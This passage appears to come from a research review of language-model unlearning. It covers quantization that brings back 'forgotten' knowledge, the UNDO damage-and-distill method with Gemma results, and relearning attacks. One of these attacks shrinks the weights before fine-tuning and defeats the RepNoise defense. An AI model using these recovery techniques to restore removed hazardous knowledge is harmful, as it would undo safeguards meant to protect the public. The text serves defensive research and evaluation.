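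Proposed remedies follow from both explanations, but they also lower the model's score for knowledge it should have kept. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For gradient ascent, this cut verbatim recall of the books after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5. Wang and colleagues rounded the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model learned to forget despite the rounding errors. With NPO on news articles, the 4-bit model's score for forgotten knowledge fell from 53.7 to 29.3, and its score for retained knowledge fell from 48.8 to 31.6.

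Other methods concentrate the update in fewer weights so that each one changes more. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) does this by selecting layers, and counts how many updates are at least half a rounding step. Sadhu and colleagues edit only 3.2% of the weights, but confining an update of fixed length to that share changes each weight only about 5.6 times as much. They therefore also enlarge every remaining small change to the width of a rounding interval.

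Passing the quantization test is weak evidence that knowledge is gone. Sadhu and colleagues found that several methods passed mainly because they had hardly changed the model, lowering accuracy on the forget set by an average of 1.6 percentage points. In Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, rounding the weights recovered none of the forgotten pictures before the networks collapsed at around 8 bits, but fine-tuning the SCRUB network recovered nearly all of them. Failing the test is much more informative, because knowledge that returns without training must still have been in the weights.

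### Damaging the network and rebuilding it

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* uses damage to remove knowledge rather than to test for it. Its first experiment shows why matching outputs isn't enough to remove knowledge. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's next-word probabilities in both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English model. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English model.

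Copying a model's outputs into another network is called distillation. Starting from random weights leaves hidden knowledge behind, but it costs about as much as pretraining. The paper's method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy instead:

1. Unlearn the unwanted ability by an ordinary method.
2. Copy the unlearned model and damage the copy's weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs.

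The damage in step 2 follows the formula

$$w_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a fresh set of random starting weights, $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the copy is a new random network.

Raising $\alpha$ made models more resistant to relearning, but repairing them took more compute. When the unwanted ability was Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, and even 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55. The noise scale $\beta$ mattered much less. With the main comparison's values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the damaged copy is $0.4\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + 0.06\,N$, so most of the damage probably comes from shrinking the old weights. The results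 are therefore more informative about heavy damage in general than about Gaussian noise.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on the forgotten material for up to 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, reported the one that recovered the most knowledge. On both tasks, UNDO resisted relearning better than the other unlearning methods, including sharpness-aware minimization, which Fan and colleagues had used. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

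That strongest setting took 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining. It mainly reduces the labeling work, since only about 0.01% of the pretraining data needs a label, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic.

The cost is a serious obstacle in larger models. For Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers could afford only 300 million tokens of repair, or 0.015% of that amount. They set $\beta = 0$, so the damage was pure shrinking, and measured general knowledge with MMLU:

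| Share of the weights removed ($\alpha$) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At 0.6, the setting that worked well in the small models, Gemma performed no better than chance. At 0.25, UNDO made the unlearning of hazardous knowledge more resistant, but its overall trade-off between resistance and loss of general knowledge was similar to that of other methods. The researchers expect better results from developers who have the original data and more computing power. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related method that repeatedly blends the weights with random starting values.

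In Hinton and Sejnowski's work, by contrast, a network damaged by noise recovered even the associations left out of retraining. The amount of damage may explain the difference. Light damage leaves traces that retraining can build on, while heavy damage destroys them, so the network has to learn again from the retraining data alone.

Light damage to the weights can help an attacker. In some relearning tests on Gemma, the researchers shrank the weights by 5% before fine-tuning. A defense called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal activity on harmful text during unlearning, was more robust to other attacks but much more vulnerable to this combination. A test that only damages the weights, or only fine-tunes them, could miss such a weakness.
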